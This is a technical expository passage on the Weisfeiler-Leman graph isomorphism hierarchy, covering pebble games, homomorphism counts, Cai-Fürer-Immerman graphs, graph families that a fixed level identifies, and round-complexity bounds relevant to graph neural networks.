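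Geerts also states this round-by-round match for whole graphs, but it can't hold exactly there. 3-WL separates the ring from the two triangles in round 0, by their starting colours, whereas every sentence has at least one quantifier. Expressing a difference in the number of $m$-tuples of some colour can take up to $m$ further quantifiers. The discrepancy disappears if both the rounds and the quantifier rank are unlimited.

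### The bijective pebble game

Lauri Hella introduced the bijective pebble game in the 1990s. Spoiler tries to show that two graphs $G$ and $H$ differ, and Duplicator tries to hide it. They have $k+1$ pairs of pebbles, all off the board at the start. If the graphs have different numbers of vertices, Spoiler wins at once. Otherwise each round goes as follows:

1. Spoiler picks up one pair of pebbles, which may already be on the board.
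2. Duplicator announces a bijection $f$ from the vertices of $G$ to those of $H$.
3. Spoiler places one pebble of the pair on a vertex $v$ of $G$ and the other on $f(v)$.

Duplicator loses if two pebbles now share a vertex, or lie on adjacent vertices, in one graph but not in the other. Duplicator also loses if the two pebbles of a pair lie on vertices with different labels. k-FWL fails to separate the graphs exactly when Duplicator can keep playing forever without losing.

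Suppose the game uses three pairs of pebbles, $G$ consists of the two triangles $abc$ and $def$, and $H$ is the ring $1,\dots,6$. In the first round, Spoiler places a pair on $a$ and $f(a)$, and we can number the ring so that $f(a)=1$. In the second round, Duplicator must send $a$ to 1 again and the neighbours $b$ and $c$ to the neighbours 2 and 6, since Spoiler would win by placing a pair on any mismatch. Say $b$ goes to 2, and Spoiler places the second pair on $b$ and 2. In the third round, Duplicator must send $c$ to a vertex adjacent to both 1 and 2. The ring has no such vertex, so Spoiler wins by placing the third pair on $c$ and whichever vertex Duplicator chose for it.

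With two pairs, Duplicator never loses on these graphs. Whenever Spoiler lifts a pair, at most one other pair is on the board, say on $v$ and $v'$. Both vertices have two neighbours and three non-neighbours, so Duplicator can send $v$ to $v'$, neighbours to neighbours and non-neighbours to non-neighbours. Whichever vertex Spoiler then chooses, the two pairs show the same adjacency in both graphs.

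The general proof uses the fact that two multisets of colours are equal exactly when some bijection matches equal colours. Suppose all $m=k+1$ pairs are on the board, on the tuples $\mathbf v$ and $\mathbf v'$. Duplicator can survive $t$ more rounds exactly when the tuples have the same m-WL colour after $t$ rounds. If they have the same colour after $t+1$ rounds and Spoiler lifts pair $i$, the multisets of replacement colours at position $i$ agree, so Duplicator has a colour-preserving bijection. If the colours differ but the pebbled vertices still define a partial isomorphism, the multisets differ at some position. Spoiler lifts that pair, and every bijection matches some two vertices whose replacement tuples have different colours after at most $t$ rounds.

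In an older version of the game, Duplicator answers each of Spoiler's vertices with a single vertex. This version matches the logic without counting. Arvind, Fuhlbrück and colleagues (2018), in *On Weisfeiler-Leman Invariance*, use it to show that 2-FWL separates graphs whose shortest cycles have different lengths when the shorter length is odd. Spoiler keeps one pebble on the shorter cycle and walks the other two around it until the cycle closes. Duplicator cannot copy the walk, because a closed walk of odd length contains an odd cycle no longer than the walk, and the other graph has no cycle that short. For even lengths, they give a three-variable sentence with counting.

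### Homomorphisms from patterns of small treewidth

A homomorphism from a pattern $F$ to a graph $G$ maps the vertices of $F$ to vertices of $G$ so that every edge of $F$ maps to an edge of $G$. Different vertices of $F$ may map to the same vertex of $G$. We write $\hom(F,G)$ for the number of homomorphisms from $F$ to $G$. A triangle has no homomorphisms to the ring. It has 12 to the two triangles, because it can map to each of them in $3!=6$ ways.

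Treewidth determines which patterns are counted at each level of the hierarchy. A tree decomposition of a pattern groups its vertices into overlapping sets, called bags, and links the bags to form a tree. Both endpoints of every edge must lie together in some bag, and the bags containing any one vertex must form a connected part of the tree. The width of the decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of the pattern is the smallest width possible.

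A tree with at least one edge has treewidth 1, because it needs only a two-vertex bag for each edge. The 6-cycle has treewidth 2, with the bags $\{1,2,3\}$, $\{1,3,4\}$, $\{1,4,5\}$ and $\{1,5,6\}$ arranged in a path. The complete graph on four vertices, $K_4$, has treewidth 3, because every covering has a bag that contains all four vertices.

Zdeněk Dvořák proved in 2010 that k-FWL fails to separate $G$ and $H$ exactly when $\hom(F,G)=\hom(F,H)$ for every graph $F$ of treewidth at most $k$. Holger Dell, Martin Grohe and Gaurav Rattan rediscovered the theorem in 2018. In *On the Power of the Weisfeiler-Leman Test for Graph Motif Parameters*, Lanzinger and Barceló (2023) extended it to graphs with labels on vertices and edges.

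The running example illustrates the theorem. A tree with $q$ edges has $6\cdot 2^q$ homomorphisms into either graph, because the first vertex can map to any of six vertices and each further vertex to either of two neighbours. Forest counts are products of tree counts, so they also agree, and colour refinement cannot distinguish the graphs. The triangle, which has treewidth 2, has 0 homomorphisms into one graph and 12 into the other, so 2-FWL does distinguish them.

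For $k=1$, the proof can follow the colours directly. Let $\hom_v(T)$ be the number of homomorphisms from a rooted tree $T$ that send the root to $v$, and let $T_1,\dots,T_r$ be the subtrees hanging from the root. Then

$$\hom_v(T)=\prod_{i=1}^{r}\ \sum_{w\in N(v)}\hom_w(T_i).$$

If $T$ has depth $t$, its count at $v$ depends only on the colour of $v$ after $t$ rounds. For the converse, suppose the neighbours of $v$ and $v'$ have different multisets of colours. By induction we can choose a rooted tree $T$ whose counts $a_w=\hom_w(T)$ differ between neighbours of different colours. Let $T_j$ be the tree whose root has a single child, with the roots of $j$ copies of $T$ merged into that child. The count of $T_j$ at $v$ is $\sum_{w\in N(v)}a_w^{\,j}$. These power sums, for $j=0,1,2,\dots$, determine the multiset of the numbers $a_w$, so some $T_j$ has different counts at $v$ and $v'$.

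At higher levels, bags take the place of edges. A round of k-FWL considers $k+1$ vertices at a time, the $k$ vertices of a tuple and a replacement vertex $w$, which is just enough for a bag of a pattern with treewidth $k$. The corresponding logic likewise has $k+1$ variables, and the game has $k+1$ pebbles. When $k=2$, a formula can describe the 6-cycle by going through its four bags in order, with $x$ fixed on vertex 1 and two more variables taking turns on the others. Spoiler can move three pebbles in the same way.

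| Test | Machine-learning name | Variables, pebble pairs, largest bag | Patterns with equal homomorphism counts when the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-FWL | 1-WL or 2-WL | 2 | forests |
| 2-FWL | 3-WL | 3 | treewidth at most 2, including all cycles |
| 3-FWL | 4-WL | 4 | treewidth at most 3, including $K_4$ |

### From homomorphisms to copies

People who look for patterns in networks usually want to count copies of a pattern, in which different pattern vertices map to different network vertices. To count these, we subtract the homomorphisms that merge vertices from the total number of homomorphisms. Each homomorphism we subtract is a map from a quotient of the pattern, a smaller graph made by merging some non-adjacent vertices.

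Take the path $P_4$ with four vertices $a$–$b$–$c$–$d$. Merging $a$ with $c$, or $b$ with $d$, gives the three-vertex path $P_3$. Doing both gives a single edge $K_2$, and merging the two ends gives a triangle $K_3$. Inclusion and exclusion then yield

$$2\cdot\mathrm{sub}(P_4,G)=\hom(P_4,G)-2\hom(P_3,G)-\hom(K_3,G)+\hom(K_2,G),$$

where $\mathrm{sub}$ is the number of copies, and the factor 2 appears because a path can be read in two directions. For the ring this is $48-48-0+12=12$, hence six copies. For the two triangles it is $48-48-12+12=0$. The path is a tree, and colour refinement determines how many homomorphisms it has, but not how many copies, because one of its quotients is a triangle.

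Arvind and colleagues determined exactly which patterns have copy counts that colour refinement determines. These are the stars and the pair of disjoint edges, with any number of isolated vertices added. All of these counts follow from the vertex degrees. A star with $s$ leaves has $\sum_v\binom{\deg v}{s}$ copies for $s\ge2$, and the number of pairs of disjoint edges is the number of all pairs of edges minus the number of pairs that share a vertex. Every other pattern has a quotient that contains a cycle.

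In general, if all quotients of a pattern have treewidth at most $k$, then k-FWL determines the number of copies. The condition is also necessary, but this took longer to prove because the high-treewidth terms might have cancelled. Two results from 2023 rule this out. Daniel Neuen showed that for every pattern $F$ of treewidth above $k$, there are graphs $G$ and $H$ that k-FWL cannot separate although $\hom(F,G)\ne\hom(F,H)$. Tim Seppelt showed that a sum of homomorphism counts agrees on all inseparable pairs only if each of its terms does.

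This holds because there is a product of graphs that satisfies $\hom(F,G\times K)=\hom(F,G)\cdot\hom(F,K)$. If k-FWL can't separate $G$ and $H$, it can't separate $G\times K$ and $H\times K$ either. Each choice of $K$ gives the terms of the sum different weights, and with enough choices, the resulting equations imply that each term has the same value for $G$ and $H$.

Lanzinger and Barceló use these results to derive a formula for the WL dimension of any quantity that is a fixed combination of homomorphism counts. In folklore numbering, the dimension is the largest treewidth among the patterns with non-zero coefficients. When the quantity is the number of copies of a pattern, the patterns with non-zero coefficients are exactly the quotients of that pattern.

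### Cycles up to length 7

2-FWL determines the number of copies of a pattern unless some quotient of the pattern has treewidth 3 or more. By a lemma of Arvind and colleagues, such a quotient exists exactly when $K_4$ is a quotient, meaning that the pattern's vertices can be split into four groups with an edge between every two groups.

Folding a cycle onto $K_4$ means taking a closed walk through $K_4$ that covers all six edges. Each vertex of $K_4$ has three edges, but a closed walk enters and leaves every vertex equally often, so it uses an even number of edge-ends there. The walk must therefore repeat an edge at each of the four vertices. This takes at least two repeated edges, so the walk has at least eight steps.

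A 7-cycle is too short. An 8-cycle is just long enough: if its vertices in order go to $A,B,A,C,B,D,C,D$, the eight steps cover all six edges of $K_4$, with $AB$ and $CD$ used twice. (Groups with edges inside them don't help shorter cycles, since those edges are lost to the walk.)

The same calculation applies to paths and matchings (sets of disjoint edges). A path can start and end at vertices of odd degree, so it needs only one repeated edge, and a matching needs none.

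| Pattern | Smallest one that folds onto $K_4$ | Copies that 2-FWL determines |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 8 edges | lengths 3 to 7 |
| Path | 7 edges, 8 vertices | up to 7 vertices |
| Matching | 6 edges | up to 5 edges |

Martin Fürer had already settled the cycles up to length 16 except for length 7, which Arvind and colleagues added. They did not need Neuen's theorem to prove the failures. 2-FWL cannot distinguish two well-known graphs on 16 vertices, the 4×4 rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, but one has 275,616 paths on eight vertices and the other has 274,560. These counts differ by less than half a percent, so a network limited to 2-FWL might still estimate such a count well.

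The limit of length 7 applies to graphs in general, but it is higher for graphs without short cycles. If 2-FWL cannot separate two graphs whose shortest cycles have length $g$, they have the same number of cycles of each length up to $2g+1$. In graphs without cycles shorter than 6, 2-FWL therefore determines the number of cycles of each length up to 13. Higher levels extend the range, but each fixed level can decide whether a graph contains a cycle of length $s$ for only finitely many $s$.

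### Induced copies and other recent results

An induced copy must also have no extra edges between its vertices. The ring and the two triangles both contain six copies of the three-vertex path, but all six are induced in the ring and none in the triangles. Writing an induced count in terms of homomorphism counts involves every graph formed by adding edges to the pattern, up to the complete graph. Counting induced copies of any pattern on $m$ vertices therefore has WL dimension exactly $m-1$, as Lanzinger and Barceló prove.

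Terms can cancel when one counts all induced subgraphs on $m$ vertices that share some property. If the property holds for every graph, the count is $\binom nm$, and all complicated terms cancel. *Counting Small Induced Subgraphs* (Curticapean and Neuen, 2024) uses Fourier analysis to show that for many other properties, a pattern with many edges does not cancel. A graph on $m$ vertices with treewidth $t$ has at most $tm$ edges, so a pattern with many edges has high treewidth, which gives lower bounds on the WL dimension.

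These dimensions guarantee only that the colours determine the count. For the same class of counts, Lanzinger and Barceló show that the count can be computed locally, by applying a fixed function to the stable colour of each $k$-tuple and summing the results over all tuples. This suits networks that end in a sum over tuples, but a network would still have to learn the function. They also give an algorithm that decides, for any fixed $k$, whether the number of copies of a pattern has dimension at most $k$, in time polynomial in the size of the pattern. Their lower bounds are worst-case, and they describe the graph pairs used to prove them as complicated and not necessarily like those met in practice.

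Transforming graphs before running the test can let a low level separate pairs that a higher level misses on the originals. The line graph has a vertex for each edge of the original and joins two of them if the edges share an endpoint. Kunisky and Sawczuk (2026) prove in *Transfer of Weisfeiler-Leman equivalence under graph operations* that for $k\ge2$, if k-FWL separates two line graphs, then (2k+1)-FWL separates the originals, and that no lower level is always enough. So 2-FWL on line graphs separates some pairs that 4-FWL misses on the originals. The upper bound holds because, in the logic, two variables for an edge's endpoints can replace one variable for the edge, so $k+1$ variables become $2k+2$, the number for level $2k+1$. Colour refinement gains nothing from line graphs, because it separates them only if it already separates the originals.

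A low level can also separate two graphs if they are very different. The edit distance between two $n$-vertex graphs is the smallest number of edges one must add or delete to make them isomorphic. *Robust Graph Isomorphism, Quadratic Assignment and VC Dimension* (Dahan, Grohe and colleagues, 2026) shows that a level proportional to $(\log n)/\varepsilon$ separates all pairs at distance at least $\varepsilon n^2$. Level $k$ fails to separate some pairs at a distance proportional to $n^2/k$, so a fixed level can miss even a sizeable difference.

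### A dense test for patterns of small cliquewidth

Dense patterns have large treewidth even when their structure is simple. For example, the complete graph on $m$ vertices has treewidth $m-1$. Cliquewidth can stay small on dense graphs. A graph has cliquewidth at most $k$ if one can build it with $k$ colours from single coloured vertices by three operations: put two graphs side by side, add all edges between two colours, or recolour all vertices of one colour with another. Complete graphs need only two colours, since one can add each new vertex in the second colour, join it to every vertex of the first, and then recolour it with the first.

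*A Dense Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm for Deciding Bounded-Cliquewidth Homomorphism Indistinguishability* (Curticapean, Neuen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a k-dimensional dense test that fails to separate two graphs if and only if every pattern of cliquewidth at most $k$ has equally many homomorphisms into both. The test colours $k$-tuples $(D_1,\dots,D_k)$ of sets of vertices instead of tuples of single vertices. It needs sets because a colour in the pattern may cover many vertices, and the test must keep track of where all of them can be mapped.

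The starting colour of a tuple is the list of sizes $|D_1|,\dots,|D_k|$. Each round refines the colours by two rules modelled on the building steps. The recolouring rule looks up the tuple in which $D_j$ replaces $D_i$. The edge-adding rule takes a signed sum over subsets of $D_i$ and $D_j$ that have all possible edges between them. The final step compares the colours of the tuples in which every set is the whole vertex set. There is also a matching logic, whose terms assign numbers to tuples of sets.

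The dense test of dimension 1 detects only differences in the number of vertices, because patterns of cliquewidth 1 have no edges. Patterns of cliquewidth 2 include all complete graphs, so dimension 2 separates the ring from the two triangles. For every $k$, dimension 2 also separates some pair of graphs that k-FWL does not. The method of Cai, Fürer and Immerman builds this pair from the complete graph on $k+2$ vertices. The dense test of dimension $2^{k+1}+2$ separates every pair that k-FWL separates.

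Colouring vertex sets takes exponential time, $4^{kn}$ times a polynomial in $n$ and $k$. In dimension 2, the ring has 4,096 pairs of vertex sets to colour, compared with 36 pairs of vertices for 2-FWL. A graph with 100 vertices has about $10^{60}$ pairs of vertex sets. A polynomial-time algorithm for dimension 2 is unlikely to exist, since Curticapean and colleagues prove that it would make the complexity classes FPT and W[1] equal, and most researchers believe these are different. Their proof does not cover other dimensions.

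The dense test has a smaller advantage over FWL on sparse graphs. If neither graph contains $t$ vertices that are all adjacent to the same $t$ others, 4kt-FWL separates the two graphs whenever the k-dimensional dense test does. Graphs of maximum degree 4, such as those of most organic molecules, satisfy this condition with $t=5$, so 40-FWL is at least as strong on them as the 2-dimensional dense test. Running 40-FWL requires far too much computation to be practical, although its running time is polynomial in the size of the graph.

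## Graph pairs that defeat each level, and graph families that do not

Every level of the hierarchy fails to separate some pair of non-isomorphic graphs. Yet for many natural families of graphs, a single low level separates each member from every graph not isomorphic to it. Level $k$ again means k-FWL.

### Two strongly regular graphs on 16 vertices

The 4×4 rook's graph has the 16 squares of a 4-by-4 chessboard as its vertices, and an edge joins any two squares in the same row or column. The Shrikhande graph has the same vertices, but each square $(a,b)$ is adjacent to $(a\pm1,b)$, $(a,b\pm1)$, $(a+1,b+1)$ and $(a-1,b-1)$. Coordinates are counted modulo 4, so the board wraps around at the sides.

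In both graphs every vertex has 6 neighbours, every two adjacent vertices have 2 common neighbours, and every two non-adjacent vertices also have 2. Graphs in which these three counts are constant are called strongly regular, and these two have the parameters (16, 6, 2, 2). *All polyhedral graphs with at most 16 vertices are Schurian* (2026) notes that no other graph has the same parameters.

To recolour a pair $(u,v)$, 2-FWL goes through all 16 vertices $w$ and records how each is related to $u$ and to $v$. The table gives the number of vertices $w$ of each kind.

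| Pair $(u,v)$ | Number of such pairs | $w$ is $u$ or $v$ | Adjacent to both | Only to $u$ | Only to $v$ | To neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 16 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Adjacent | 96 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Different, non-adjacent | 144 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The four parameters determine every number in the table, so the table is the same for both graphs and no colour splits. 2-FWL stops with its three starting colours and cannot separate the graphs. The same happens with any two strongly regular graphs that share their parameters. *On the Combinatorial Power of the Weisfeiler-Lehman Algorithm* (Fürer, 2017) describes strongly regular graphs as exactly those on which 2-FWL does not refine the starting colours.

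The graphs differ in how the neighbours of a single vertex are connected. In the rook's graph, the six neighbours form two triangles, one from the row and one from the column, while in the Shrikhande graph they form a 6-cycle. A complete subgraph on four vertices, $K_4$, consists of a vertex and a triangle among its neighbours. The rook's graph therefore has $16\cdot 2/4=8$ of them, its four rows and four columns, and the Shrikhande graph has none.

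3-FWL detects this difference in its first round. Both graphs have 192 ordered triples of mutually adjacent vertices. In the rook's graph, each triple has one other vertex adjacent to all three, and in the Shrikhande graph no triple does.

2-FWL also fails to distinguish some pairs of vertices within the Shrikhande graph. Each vertex has nine non-neighbours and shares exactly two neighbours with each of them. These two shared neighbours are non-adjacent for three of the nine and adjacent for the other six. 2-FWL gives all nine pairs the same colour, so a network limited to 2-FWL could not give them different outputs, for instance when predicting missing edges.

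Running 2-FWL on the line graphs, whose vertices are the edges of the original graphs, separates the two graphs. Two disjoint edges belong to a $K_4$ exactly when four other edges connect their endpoints, and those four edges are their common neighbours in the line graph. One round of 2-FWL counts the common neighbours of each pair of vertices. Each $K_4$ contains six ordered pairs of disjoint edges, so one round determines the number of $K_4$s in any graph, as *On the Expressive Power of Implicit Line-Graph Higher-Order Weisfeiler--Leman* (2026) shows.

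At higher levels, far fewer graphs keep their starting colours unchanged. Cameron and Gol'fand independently proved that 5-FWL splits at least one starting colour on every graph except the 5-cycle, the 3×3 rook's graph, disjoint unions of equally large complete graphs, and the complements of those unions. According to Cai and colleagues, this result was one reason to hope that some fixed level would solve graph isomorphism. In any pair that defeats level 5 or higher, the colours must split, but in the same way in both graphs.

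### The Cai-Fürer-Immerman construction

Cai, Fürer and Immerman built such pairs for every level in 1992. Their construction starts from a connected base graph whose vertices all have degree at least two. In the compact form used by Grohe, Lichter and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing CFI Graphs and Lower Bounds for the Weisfeiler-Leman Refinements*, it has three steps:

1. Replace each base vertex $v$ by a gadget. The gadget has one vertex $(v,S)$ for every set $S$ that contains an even number of the base edges at $v$, and no edges inside it. Give each gadget its own colour.
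2. For each base edge $e=uv$, join $(u,S)$ to $(v,T)$ if $S$ and $T$ both contain $e$ or both omit it. This gives the untwisted graph.
3. For the second graph, choose one base edge $e$ and reverse its rule, so that $(u,S)$ and $(v,T)$ are adjacent if exactly one of $S$ and $T$ contains $e$. This is the twisted graph.

The smallest case, with a triangle as the base graph, gives the running example. Each base vertex has two edges, so its gadget has two vertices, one for the empty set and one for the set of both edges. Without a twist, the three empty-set vertices form one triangle and the three full-set vertices form another. Twisting one base edge crosses the two connections there and joins the triangles into a 6-cycle.

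With $K_4$ as the base graph, each gadget has four vertices, and each graph has 16. *Decomposition Profiles and Weisfeiler-Leman Dimension for Graphs of Bounded Rank Width* (Kalampakas, 2026) shows that, without gadget colours, the untwisted graph is the rook's graph and the twisted one is the Shrikhande graph.

A parity argument shows that the two graphs are not isomorphic. In the untwisted graph, the vertices $(v,\varnothing)$ form a copy of the base graph with one vertex in each gadget. If the twisted graph also had such a copy, with vertices $(v,S_v)$, the sizes of the sets $S_v$ would have an even sum, because each size is even. But each untwisted base edge lies in both or neither of the sets at its ends and contributes 2 or 0 to the sum, while the twisted edge lies in exactly one and contributes 1. The sum would then be odd, so no such copy exists. An isomorphism that respects the colours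 would carry the copy in the untwisted graph to one in the twisted graph, so there is no such isomorphism.

This argument does not depend on which edge has the twist, and renaming vertices can move the twist to another edge. Let $e$ and $e'$ be two base edges at $v$. Renaming each $(v,S)$ by switching whether $e$ is in $S$ and whether $e'$ is in $S$ keeps the number of edges in $S$ even and reverses the rule at both edges. If only $e$ had a twist, this moves it to $e'$. Repeating this step moves the twist along any path in the base graph. Two twists on the same edge cancel, so only the parity of the number of twists matters.

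If the base graph is complete, the gadget colours are unnecessary, because a complete subgraph with as many vertices as there are gadgets must contain one vertex from each gadget. The untwisted graph has one such subgraph for every set of base edges that includes an even number of edges at each vertex. A connected base graph with $n$ vertices and $m$ edges has $2^{m-n+1}$ such sets.

| Base graph | Vertices in each graph | Untwisted graph | Twisted graph | Missed by | Separated by |
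|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $K_3$ | 6 | 2 triangles | none | 1-FWL | 2-FWL |
| $K_4$ | 16 | 8 copies of $K_4$ | none | 2-FWL | 3-FWL |
| $K_5$ | 40 | 64 copies of $K_5$ | none | 3-FWL | 4-FWL |

### Why too few pebbles cannot find the twist

The failures in the table follow from the bijective pebble game, in which k-FWL corresponds to $k+1$ pairs of pebbles. With $K_{k+2}$ as the base graph, matching each vertex of the untwisted graph with the vertex of the same name in the twisted graph preserves all adjacencies except those between the two gadgets at the ends of the twisted edge. Spoiler therefore wins only by placing pebbles in both gadgets.

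Duplicator keeps at least one end of the twisted edge free of pebbles. Suppose the twist lies on the edge $fy$ and gadget $f$ is free. When Spoiler lifts a pair, at most $k$ pairs remain on the $k+2$ gadgets, so some other gadget $x$ is also free. Duplicator announces the current matching on every gadget except $f$, where it uses the matching that results from moving the twist from $fy$ to $fx$. If Spoiler places the pebbles in another gadget, $f$ is still free. If Spoiler places them in $f$, the twist has moved to $fx$, and $x$ is free. Spoiler never wins, so k-FWL cannot separate the two graphs.

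The graphs have different numbers of copies of $K_{k+2}$, which has treewidth $k+1$, so (k+1)-FWL separates them although k-FWL does not. The hierarchy is therefore strict, meaning that each folklore level separates some pair that the level below does not.

Grohe and colleagues describe the general case as a cops-and-robber game on the base graph. The robber sits on the twisted edge, and each pair of pebbles is a cop. In each round, one cop flies to an announced vertex, and before it lands the robber may move along any path free of the other cops. The robber loses when cops occupy both ends of its edge. Seymour and Thomas proved that $k+1$ cops can catch the robber exactly when the base graph has treewidth at most $k$. With coloured gadgets, k-FWL therefore separates the twisted graph from the untwisted one exactly when the base graph has treewidth at most $k$.

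Complete base graphs make the construction needlessly large, because each extra edge at a base vertex doubles the size of its gadget. Cai and colleagues used base graphs of degree three that stay well connected when any small set of vertices is removed. If Spoiler has too few pebbles to break up the base graph, one connected part without pebbles contains more than half of the base vertices. Any two such parts overlap, so Duplicator can carry the twist from one to the next as Spoiler moves. In some base graphs, Spoiler would need pebbles on a fixed fraction of all vertices to prevent this.

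Their original gadget also keeps the final graphs 3-regular. It places a pair of vertices at each end of every base edge, one for the sets that contain the edge and one for the sets that omit it. A base vertex of degree three becomes four vertices for the sets and six for the pairs, each with exactly three neighbours. They prove that for every $k\ge1$ there are two non-isomorphic 3-regular graphs with $O(k)$ vertices that k-FWL cannot separate.

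Therefore, no fixed level can solve graph isomorphism, even for graphs of degree three. To separate all non-isomorphic graphs on $n$ vertices, the level must grow linearly with $n$, so the number of tuples to colour grows faster than exponentially in $n$.

Other methods can distinguish these pairs efficiently. Cai and colleagues give a linear-time procedure that puts their graphs into a standard form, essentially by determining whether the number of twists is odd. The DeepWL framework of Grohe, Schweitzer and Wiebking is closer to the hierarchy and also separates the pairs in polynomial time. *Recent Advances on the Graph Isomorphism Problem* explains that DeepWL colours long tuples, but only a small selection of them.

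### Families that a fixed level identifies

A level identifies a graph if it separates the graph from every non-isomorphic graph, including those outside the family. For each family, the table gives the lowest level (in folklore numbering) known to identify every member.

| Family | Level that is enough | Known lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Forests | 1 | 1 |
| Interval graphs | 2 | 2 |
| Planar graphs | 3 | 2 |
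| Graphs drawn without crossings on a surface of Euler genus $g$ | $4g+3$ | linear in $g$ |
| Graphs of treewidth at most $k$ | $k$ | $\lceil k/2\rceil-3$ |
| Graphs of rank width at most $k$ | $3k+1$ | linear in $k$ |
| 3-regular graphs | no fixed level | – |

*Recent Advances on the Graph Isomorphism Problem* surveys most of these results. The ring and the two triangles give the lower bound for planar graphs, and Kiefer, Ponomarenko and Schweitzer proved the upper bound of 3. Whether 2-FWL identifies every planar graph was still open when the survey appeared.

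Martin Grohe proved more generally that, for each fixed graph $H$, a single level identifies every graph that does not have $H$ as a minor. A minor of a graph is any graph obtained from it by deleting vertices and edges and by contracting edges, which merges their endpoints. Planar graphs are one example, since none has $K_5$ as a minor. The theorem shows that a level exists for each $H$, but the explicit values in the table needed separate proofs.

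Dense graphs have large complete minors, so they need a different measure of simplicity. Rank width is defined by splitting the vertex set in two, then splitting each part again until only single vertices remain. For each part, the adjacencies between its vertices and all other vertices form a matrix of zeros and ones, whose rank is computed modulo 2. The rank width is the smallest possible value of the largest rank, over all ways of splitting the vertex set. Complete graphs with at least two vertices have rank width 1.

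For rank width at most $k\ge1$, Grohe and Neuen proved that level $3k+4$ is enough, and Levet, Rombach and Sieger lowered this to $3k+3$. In October 2026 Kalampakas lowered it to $3k+1$. The factor of 3 arises because, when a part splits into two, the proof must track the boundaries of the part and both its pieces, and each boundary needs at most $k$ pebbles. Two more pebbles mark a vertex and the reply to it, for a total of $3k+2$ pebbles, which corresponds to level $3k+1$.

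Cai-Fürer-Immerman graphs show that the required level must grow linearly with rank width, so only the constant factor can still be improved. For rank width at most 2, the required level is between 2 and 7. Even with the improved bound, the resulting isomorphism test is slow, taking time $O(n^8\log n)$ at rank width 2.

Some highly symmetric families remain unsettled, including circulant graphs. The vertices of a circulant graph can be placed around a circle so that whether two are adjacent depends only on the distance and direction from one to the other. Level 3 identifies every circulant graph whose number of vertices is a prime power. *On the Weisfeiler-Leman Dimension of Circulant Graphs* (Wu and Ponomarenko, 2024) proves that a circulant graph with $n$ vertices can be distinguished from all other circulant graphs at a level of at most 3 plus the number of prime factors of $n$, counted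 with repetition. This bound is probably far from exact. For 64 vertices it gives 9, although 3 is enough. Nobody knows whether a single level suffices for all circulant graphs.

### Worst cases and typical graphs

To prove that one test is strictly stronger than another, it is enough to find one pair of graphs that only the stronger test distinguishes. Such pairs are extremely rare among all graphs, because the fraction of graphs that colour refinement identifies tends to 1 as the number of vertices grows.

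Babai, Erdős and Selkow first showed that colour refinement fails on at most a fraction $n^{-1/7}$ of all $n$-vertex graphs. This bound is weak, since it still allows failure on one in ten graphs with ten million vertices. Babai and Kučera later reduced the fraction to $c^{-n\log n/\log\log n}$ for some constant $c>1$, which falls faster than exponentially. Fürer notes that in almost all graphs, every vertex has its own colour after two rounds. Colour refinement gives every vertex of a regular graph the same colour, but 2-FWL identifies almost all regular graphs.

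Most datasets look quite different from uniformly random graphs, on which 3-FWL and higher levels would have no pairs left to separate. In a uniformly random graph with 100 vertices, each vertex has about 50 neighbours, whereas a carbon atom has at most four. Molecules also contain repeated groups and symmetric rings, which a random graph almost never has. So neither the random-graph theorems nor the Cai-Fürer-Immerman pairs show whether colour refinement is good enough for molecules.

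The results on graph families are more relevant to real data. The graphs of most organic molecules are planar, so 3-FWL separates each of them from every non-isomorphic graph, and higher levels cannot separate any more. Whether a given dataset needs more than colour refinement has to be tested on that dataset.

### How many rounds the tests need

The levels so far allow any number of rounds. Colour refinement stops after at most $n-1$ rounds on $n$ vertices, because every round before the last creates at least one new colour. Some graphs need that many rounds. The same argument gives a bound of $n^k-1$ rounds for k-FWL, but this bound is not tight.

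| Test | Upper bound on rounds | Rounds that some graphs need |
|---|---|---|
| Colour refinement | $n-1$ | $n-1$ |
| 2-FWL | $O(n\log n)$ | order $n$ |
| 3-FWL | $O(n^2\log n)$ | order $n^{3/2}$ |
| k-FWL, $k\ge2$ | $O(n^{k-1}\log n)$ | order $n^{k/2}$ |

In 2001, Fürer proved a linear lower bound on the number of rounds for every $k$, using a grid with $k$ rows and $n$ columns as the base graph. On this grid, $k+1$ cops can catch the robber by forming a cordon across it and advancing one square at a time. The chase lasts about $n$ rounds, which is linear in the size of the resulting graphs because, for fixed $k$, their number of vertices is proportional to $n$.

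Grohe and colleagues obtained the bound of order $n^{k/2}$ by letting distant base vertices share a gadget. Within each row the gadgets repeat periodically, so a very long grid needs only a few of them. If the periods of different rows have few common factors, the overall pattern takes a long time to repeat. But the proof requires every prime power that appears in one period to appear in at least one other, because entirely coprime periods would make the gadgets depend on one another across the whole grid. The chase still lasts about as long as on the full grid, although the graphs are far smaller.

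Moderately raising the level does not always make separation fast. In *Truly Supercritical Trade-offs for Resolution, Cutting Planes, Monotone Circuits, and Weisfeiler–Leman*, de Rezende, Fleming and colleagues (2024) prove that for any $k\ge2$ and any $c$ from 1 to $k-1$, there are pairs of graphs that k-FWL separates, but on which even (k+c−1)-FWL needs at least on the order of $n^{k/(c+1)}$ rounds.

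For $k=4$ this gives three kinds of pairs, all of which 4-FWL can separate:

- with $c=1$, 4-FWL needs on the order of $n^2$ rounds;
- with $c=2$, 5-FWL still needs on the order of $n^{4/3}$;
- with $c=3$, 6-FWL still needs on the order of $n$.

These results concern very large graphs. The explicit bound is $(2^{-(c+10)}k^{-3}n)^{k/(c+1)}$ rounds. For $k=2$ and $c=1$, it equals $n/16{,}384$, which is less than one round for any graph with fewer than 16,384 vertices.

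A network that performs at most one round of a test per layer needs at least as many layers as the test needs rounds. A message-passing network can need $n-1$ layers to tell apart two vertices of an $n$-vertex graph. A network with a fixed number of layers therefore has less separating power than the full test at its level, and on large enough graphs, moving up a few levels does not always make up for the missing layers.

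Such depth, like a high level, is needed only in the worst case. Two rounds are enough on a typical random graph. For some graph families, a higher level reduces the number of rounds. Levet, Rombach and Sieger showed that level $6k+3$ needs only $O(\log n)$ rounds on graphs of rank width at most $k$, whereas Kalampakas's level $3k+1$ has no such guarantee. At rank width 1, these are levels 9 and 4, which colour $10^{18}$ and $10^8$ tuples respectively on a graph of 100 vertices. The shallower level-9 network would therefore need far more memory than any computer has.

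## Networks that simulate the tests on tuples

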